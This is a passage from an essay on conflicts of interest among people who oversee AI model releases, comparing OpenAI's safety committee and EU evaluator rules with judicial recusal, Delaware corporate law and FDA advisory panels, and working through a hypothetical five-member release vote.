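Having to sell assets because of a conflict can be expensive. Federal officials and judges who must do so can usually postpone the tax on their gains by reinvesting in government bonds or diversified funds, but private overseers don't get this relief. A former OpenAI employee with $3 million of stock that cost her almost nothing might owe about $1 million in federal and California tax. She would probably also need OpenAI's cooperation to sell, because its shares are not listed. It would be better to settle this before she takes the position, so that she doesn't have to ask the company for help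 while reviewing its next model.

Divestment does not remove a friendship at the company, gratitude or the hope of a job. If one of those ties affects nearly everything an overseer decides, the remaining option is to replace her. Her earlier votes still stand, and somebody has to decide what to do about them.

In deciding whether to set aside the ruling in *Liljeberg*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered the risk of injustice to the parties and in other cases, and the damage to public confidence. An AI company could reopen an approval by giving the same evidence to people without the conflict of interest. If they disagreed with the first decision, the company could withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it could not take back published weights, the numbers that make a model work.

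### When too few members are left

Recusal works only when someone else can decide. In *United States v. Will* (1980), federal judges sued because Congress had cancelled or reduced judicial pay increases, and every federal judge had a stake in the result. The Supreme Court heard the case under the rule of necessity, which allows a conflicted judge to sit when no other judge can. The rule goes back at least to 1430, when it allowed the chancellor of Oxford to judge a case to which he was a party. In *Will*, the justices ruled for the judges on two of the four years in dispute.

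The rule is sensible when the alternative is no decision at all. An AI company has a weaker claim to it because it can appoint more people. If every member of its safety committee owns company shares, the company has created the necessity itself.

Withdrawals can leave the US Supreme Court unable to hear a case, because it needs at least six of its nine justices. In May 2025, five justices withdrew from a copyright suit against the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates and his publisher, Penguin Random House, which had published or agreed to publish books by several of the justices. The lower court's ruling for Coates and the publisher therefore stood.

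OpenAI's SSC could run out of members much sooner. 80,000 Hours named four members in November 2025: Zico Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If all four are still members, Christiano is the fifth. Under Delaware's default rules, a committee of five needs three members present for a valid meeting, and a majority of those present decides. Two members could therefore approve a model. If three had to withdraw, the other two could not hold a valid meeting. The Foundation may have set different numbers in the committee's unpublished terms.

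OpenAI's rules determine what happens to a model when the committee cannot meet. If a release needs the committee's approval, the model has to wait. If a release goes ahead unless the committee stops it, three recusals would let the model through, and managers who wanted a quick launch would have a reason to welcome them. Either arrangement is possible because the SSC has both a right of approval and the power to halt a release, but requiring approval is much safer.

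Delaware also allows bylaws that let a committee's remaining members appoint another director in place of a disqualified one. The Foundation has six directors who are not on the SSC. One is Altman, and four others appear on Not For Private Gain's list of commercial ties. The sixth, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, is not on that list, but she also sits on the PBC's board. The Foundation would have better substitutes if it chose one or two in advance.

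### Rules for Europe's experts and evaluators

Under the EU AI Act, members of the scientific panel that can alert the European Commission to dangerous models must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, including rivals of the company under review. They may not take instructions from anyone in this work, and each must publish a declaration of interests. The Commission's AI Office must run procedures to prevent and manage conflicts of interest.

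Under these rules, an outsider can read an expert's declaration and point out what is missing, and a body with no AI products to sell deals with the conflict. The Commission's 2025 rules allow the panel up to sixty members, so it could exclude several from a case and still do its work. Being strict with the panel is easier than being strict with the SSC, however, because the panel gives advice and raises alarms but does not approve releases.

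The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is less exacting. It is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. For the most capable models, signatories promise to have independent external evaluators test for serious risks. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search properly and cannot find anyone qualified.

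The code requires a qualified evaluator to know the type of risk, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. It has no comparable list of ties that would make her dependent on the company, which also chooses her. The EU is therefore stricter about the independence of experts who advise the Commission than about that of people who test a model before its release.

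Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that assess them, or make payment depend on the findings. The forum has also published a longer standard, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to report the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 misses some obvious conflicts. On its checklist, evaluators report whether they "simultaneously work" for the company under review or a direct competitor, so someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives the example of an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic during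 METR's assessment of the company. He cites METR's own disclosures, so METR evidently told its readers more than the AEF-1 question required.

AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose any stake held in it by a competitor of the company it evaluates, but does not forbid the stake. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. If Anthropic still has the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which might address some of what AEF-1 misses.

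Transluce also has something like a right of appeal. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can take the dispute to the company's executives and then to the SSC, or raise its concerns with the SSC directly. The committee will receive the unredacted report. This is better than leaving the final decision to the managers whose tests Transluce is reviewing. Transluce calls the SSC "an independent oversight committee", but no court or regulator has publicly ruled on whether its members are independent.

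## Independence and expertise on one committee

Strict independence rules could leave an AI company with overseers who know little about how its models work. Most people who understand frontier models have worked for a company that builds them, used its money or computing power, or trained with someone who did. If a committee excludes them all, its members may have to rely on the company's managers to explain test results, which would also reduce the committee's independence.

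### When outside directors help and when they hurt

Economists have found it hard to measure whether outside directors help, because companies choose their own boards. A company in trouble may bring in outsiders, and a simple comparison would then make the outsiders look like the cause of the trouble. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, avoided this problem by studying a rule change. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required every member of an audit committee to be an independent director, and the stock exchanges soon required independent majorities on boards. Some companies already complied, while others had to add outsiders however well they were doing, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

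One study found that the effect of adding outsiders to a company's board depended on how hard it was for them to learn about the company. Performance improved if the information was easy to get and got worse if it was hard to get.

In a 2007 draft, whose figures may differ from the published ones, Duchin and colleagues studied 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005. They counted a company as hard to learn about if few stock analysts followed it, or if the analysts' earnings forecasts disagreed or turned out wrong. A typical increase in the share of outsiders (one standard deviation) was associated with a return on assets 1.6 percentage points higher at companies that were easy to learn about and 2.2 points lower at those that were hard. Across all companies, the two effects cancelled out.

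An AI company's safety work is very hard to learn about from outside, since the models are unreleased and the test results confidential. But the research doesn't show that outsiders make bad safety overseers. The researchers measured profits and share values, and an overseer who rightly delays a dangerous model may lower both. Their measure of information would also mislead here, because analysts may forecast Anthropic's sales very accurately without knowing whether its next model could help someone make a pathogen.

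The explanation for the result still matters. An outsider who cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one may block the good one and approve the bad one. But learning about a company can be made easier. A committee with its own specialists and direct access to test data can learn much more than one that reads a summary the night before, even with the same members.

### Votes on American drug panels

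The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a shortage of independent experts for decades. It decides whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell, and for some drugs it first asks an advisory committee of outside scientists, doctors and patients. The members discuss the evidence in public and usually vote, but the FDA makes the decision. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed FDA staff and former committee members for a 2008 report. They generally agreed that the FDA wanted the same experts that industry wanted for its research. *Conflicted scientists* (McComas, 2005) calls this the "shared pool" dilemma.

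Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), the largest study of how these experts vote, covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had financial ties to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, with members who had no ties to any affected company, and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of a yes vote are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so a ratio of 2 means that the tied members' odds were twice those of the members without ties.

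The last column of this table converts her ratios into percentages for a drug on which a member without ties would be equally likely to vote either way.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Served on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

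Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, told a conference of health economists that financial ties can matter a great deal, but that the nature of the tie needs examining. AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened* reports her estimate that support rose from 50% to 85% among members who sat on a sponsor's advisory board or had an ownership stake.

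The votes alone cannot show that the money changed anyone's mind. A company may invite a scientist onto its advisory board because she already thinks its drug works. But the study may understate the effect of the largest stakes, because the FDA had excluded some members with conflicts before they could vote.

### Why earlier researchers found less

In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 76 meetings about particular drugs from 2001 to 2004 and found only a weak link between members' financial ties and their votes. Excluding every member with a conflict made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but never changed the result. Members with ties to a competitor were somewhat more likely to support the drug, the opposite of what their financial interests would suggest.

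Consultants working for the FDA extended the data to early 2008 and found no evidence that members tended to vote for their own financial interests (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, 2009). The Searle Civil Justice Institute at George Mason University reached a similar conclusion from 5,719 votes in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013). Experts with conflicts voted for approval 64.2% of the time and experts without them 62.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The institute's board of overseers included lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, though the institute says independent reviewers check its research.

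These results conflict with Pham-Kanter's less than they appear to. In the George Mason data for 2002 to 2012, 89.1% of conflicts involved a competitor and only 24.5% involved the sponsor, with some members having both. An average over all members with conflicts would hide a strong effect among the few tied only to the sponsor. Lurie and colleagues could compare individual votes by members with and without sponsor ties in only eleven meetings, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

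Members with conflicts of interest have occasionally decided a committee's vote. In February 2005, a panel of 32 considered whether three painkillers posed too great a heart risk to be sold. Ten members had been paid consultants to the drugs' makers. CJR (2005), citing *The New York Times*, noted that these ten voted 9 to 1 both to keep Bextra on the market and to let Vioxx return. The other members opposed Bextra by 12 to 8 and Vioxx by 14 to 8, so without the ten, the panel would have voted against both drugs.

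Joseph Golec and James Cooper of the George Mason group tried to test whether the conflicted members were wrong by comparing committees' recommendations with the FDA's final decisions. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports that committees whose conflicts favoured the drug recommended approval 80% of the time, against 69% for committees without conflicts. The FDA's corresponding approval rates were 90% and 71%. Golec and Cooper saw little sign of bias. But the FDA had heard the committees' advice before it decided, so its agreement is weak evidence that the advice was sound. As Gaffney pointed out, Golec and Cooper also did not check which drugs later turned out to be unsafe.

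Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand's review of eighteen studies, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, finds mixed evidence on members' votes. The review supports treating a paid adviser to one company much more strictly than a researcher who works with several. For AI, though, ties to several companies may be less reassuring. A drug company can gain when the FDA turns down a competitor's drug, so an adviser with ties to both companies has opposing incentives. AI companies compete too, but all of them might prefer an overseer who sets a low standard for safety tests, because the same standard could later apply to their own models.

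### How the FDA makes exceptions for scarce experts

Before a meeting, committee members tell the FDA about related investments, contracts and grants, including those of their spouses and dependent children. If the agency's staff find a conflict, they can exclude the member or seek a waiver. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), the law allows a waiver if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the member's work, or if the need for her expertise outweighs the risk. At least fifteen days before the meeting, the FDA must publish its reasons for granting the waiver and the type and size of the interest.

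GAO examined the two committees that review opioids. For 17 meetings between June 2018 and May 2025, the FDA issued 496 invitations, recorded 15 recusals and granted one waiver. The waiver went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing companies that the meeting could affect. The FDA wanted the member's expertise, and noted that the stock made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate. This comparison resembles the Delaware approach of comparing a stake with the person's wealth.

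The FDA's cancer drugs committee needed more exceptions. It received 24 waivers in roughly the same period, while nine of the agency's other drug committees received none.

It is unclear how much expertise the FDA would lose if it granted no waivers. FDAnews' *Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest May Be Unavoidable* reported that consultants the agency hired in 2007 found that more experienced members were more likely to have a waiver. The median interest was only $14,500. FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007) reported that several public interest groups reanalysed the study and told the FDA it could easily find qualified people without conflicts. If the typical stake is that small, a third option, besides granting a waiver or finding someone else, is to ask the expert to sell it.

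The FDA's system has a clear advantage over OpenAI's arrangement, in which the company's board rules on its own members. A drug's maker has no say in whether a conflicted expert may vote on its drug. But the FDA's system is not fully open. In 2019 the FDA withdrew its guidance on how it judges financial conflicts, and it had not replaced it by March 2026. It also doesn't publish the separate permissions it gives to members whose relationships only look bad, including the seven it gave for the opioid meetings.

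### Five overseers and one release

Suppose an AI company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Its chief executive owns 15% of the shares and wants to release it next week. The company is not listed on a stock exchange, so a Delaware court would apply only the ordinary presumption of independence. Five overseers have to decide:

- **A professor** studies how AI models fail. The company gives her laboratory free computing worth $2 million a year, about 60% of what it uses, and decides each June whether to continue.
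- **The head of a customer firm** sells security software built on the company's models. His stake in the firm is worth $40 million, most of his wealth, and he expects the new model to add 15% to its value.
- **A former employee** spent six years at the company and left four years ago. He has sold all his shares and never worked on this model.
- **A campaigner** signed an open letter two years ago calling for a pause in training more powerful models. She has since left her campaign group and has said nothing about this model.
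- **A retired official** used to run a national emergency agency. His only investments are index funds.

The table applies Delaware's test for directors and the federal test for judges to each of them.

| Overseer | Delaware test | Judicial test | What the committee would lose without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | Probably fails | Fails | The only member who can check the experiments |
| Head of customer firm | Fails | Fails | Knowledge of how buyers will use the model |
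| Former employee | Passes | Probably passes | Knowledge of how the company works |
| Campaigner | Passes | Close, but probably passes | The member most willing to refuse |
| Retired official | Passes | Passes | Experience of planning for disasters |

The professor gains nothing from the release itself, so she is disinterested. But the company can take away most of her computing in June, which gives her the same problem as the director with a consulting contract in *Orman*. Tenure protects her salary but not her experiments. If the company supplied only 5% of her computing, a Delaware judge would probably accept her as independent. Free computing isn't on the list of conflicts for federal judges, but an informed observer could reasonably doubt her impartiality.

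The head of the customer firm expects to make $6 million from the release. That gain is material by any standard, since it equals 15% of his stake in the firm, which is most of what he owns. He also owes loyalty to the firm's other stockholders, who want the new model too. He owns no part of the AI company, so the rule against holding even one share doesn't apply to him. A judge in his position would still have to withdraw, because the decision could substantially affect his other interests.

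The former employee passes the Delaware test partly because of the burden of proof. Nobody has said how often he sees his old manager, and a challenger would have to supply that fact. If he had to prove his own independence, as members of a special litigation committee do, he would have to describe the friendship himself and might fail. The judicial test would exclude him if he had designed the model's safeguards, but his past employment alone is a weaker objection after four years.

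The campaigner has an opinion but no tie to anyone who gains from the release, so a challenger would have little basis under Delaware law for disputing her independence. The judicial test is harder for her to meet, because someone who thinks that nobody should train more powerful models may seem to have rejected this one already. But the model now exists, and she could consistently regret its training and still think it safe to sell. She should stay on the committee if she can name test results that would persuade her to approve it.

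The retired official's index funds raise no problem under either test.

Three members remain, just enough for a valid meeting under Delaware's default rules. None of them has recently worked with a frontier model. According to the risk report, the model broke into a protected test system in 8% of attempts, which may sound reassuring. The professor would have asked how many attempts an attacker gets. If attempts are independent and each has an 8% chance of success, an attacker who makes twenty has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. The head of the customer firm could have added that his own software makes hundreds of attempts overnight.

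### Advice without a vote

The professor and the head of the customer firm could instead explain what they know and leave the decision to the other three. Suppose the campaigner will oppose the release and the former employee will support it because he trusts the safeguards. The official would accept an 8% chance of a break-in but not an 81% chance.

If the committee excludes the two conflicted members completely, nobody mentions repeated attempts and the release passes by two votes to one. If all five vote, the official changes his mind, but the professor and the head of the customer firm persuade themselves that the safeguards will hold, and the release passes by three to two. If the two conflicted members advise without voting, the release fails by two to one.

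The votes are invented, but they show how complete exclusion can lead to a worse decision than a conflict would. They also depend on the professor speaking up. If she is worried about June and keeps quiet about repeated attempts, the model goes out just as it would have without her.

Many people who have sat on drug panels think experts with conflicts of interest should take part without voting. Pink Sheet's *Current, Former US FDA Adcomm Members' Reform Idea* (2024) describes a survey of more than 400 members in which 67% held this view, 23% would let these experts vote, and 10% would keep them out. A firm that prepares drug companies for these meetings ran the survey, and only a quarter of the people it contacted replied. Still, panel members know better than most what a committee loses when an expert is absent.

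The main objection is that a persuasive expert can influence a decision without a vote. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA itself has said a member's "main impact" is the contribution to the discussion. The Pennsylvania judge whose vote had not been needed could likewise have influenced the other judges. An adviser should therefore answer questions on the record and leave before the members deliberate.

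Members can also weigh advice by who gives it. When the professor warns that the company's test is misleading, she risks losing access to the company's computing, so her warning deserves extra attention. When she says that the test is sound, the committee should ask for a check by someone who doesn't need that computing. Members shouldn't rely on discounting her reassurance themselves, because people in the coin-jar experiment discounted biased advice too little.

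Much of the objection to strict independence no longer applies if the experts who advise the committee don't vote. The committee needs someone to explain why 8% can become 81%, but that person could be an employee of the committee, an embedded evaluator or a professor with a different source of computing. The voting members need enough knowledge to follow the explanation and ask what would happen with a hundred attempts, because three people who could not follow it would be a poor safeguard however independent they were.

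### How AI releases differ from lawsuits and company deals

In a lawsuit, the people with the most to lose are usually parties to the case. They look for the judge's conflicts of interest because they will suffer from them. Stockholders have a similar reason to examine directors. But if the hypothetical model helps criminals shut down a hospital, the patients will have had no part in the committee's decision and no chance to ask about the professor's computing.

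Drug panels try to fill this gap with members who represent patients and consumers. Kanter and Mankowitz looked at 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38%, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy organisation that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the organisation had received money from the sponsor of the drug under review. The researchers did not test whether this affected votes. Even so, an AI committee that appointed a public representative would need to ask who funds that person's organisation.

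Secrecy is another difference. Pham-Kanter could study thousands of votes because drug panels meet in public and the FDA publishes transcripts. Courts publish their reasons too, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over its directors' emails. An AI committee has good reasons to keep some evidence secret, such as the method a model used to break into a system, but much less reason to hide how each member voted a year earlier. Without the votes, nobody outside can find out whether members who receive free computing approve more models than the others.

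AI companies also need decisions much more often. The two opioid committees met 17 times in almost seven years, while an AI committee that considered a release every three weeks would meet 17 times in one year. Fifteen days' public notice of each waiver would take up most of the time between meetings, so the committee would have to deal with most conflicts of interest once, when members are appointed. Because meetings are so frequent, a member who blocks a model may also need help from the same managers two weeks later, whereas a judge seldom has to work with the losing side again so soon.

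A series of decisions gives outsiders more evidence of bias than a single decision, but still not much. If a conflict of interest raised a member's approval rate from 50% to 60%, it would add fewer than two approvals in 17 votes, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Only a very large bias would show up within a year or two.

The two possible mistakes also do very different amounts of harm. In most civil cases, a judge or jury asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, and a mistake in either direction does about the same harm. Suppose instead that releasing a dangerous model would do 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, and that a delay would give the company time to fix any fault. The committee should then delay whenever it thinks the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 1%.

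With such a low threshold, a small bias can matter a lot. If a friendship leads a member to put the risk at 0.5% when she would otherwise have put it at 2%, she will vote for a release she should have opposed. A shift of 1.5 percentage points would hardly ever change the result of a civil trial. This is a reason to worry about ties that a Delaware judge would consider too weak to matter.

The difference in expected losses is also a reason to be stricter about ties that favour release than about those that favour delay. In this example, an overcautious member can cause at most one needless delay per model. A member who dismisses a real 20% chance of disaster causes an expected loss about 19 times as large as the loss from one such delay. But needless delays add up when decisions come so often. If the campaigner could block every model and all 17 in a year were safe, the total loss would be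 almost as large as the expected loss from that one reckless approval, and part of it would fall on people who might have benefited from the models.
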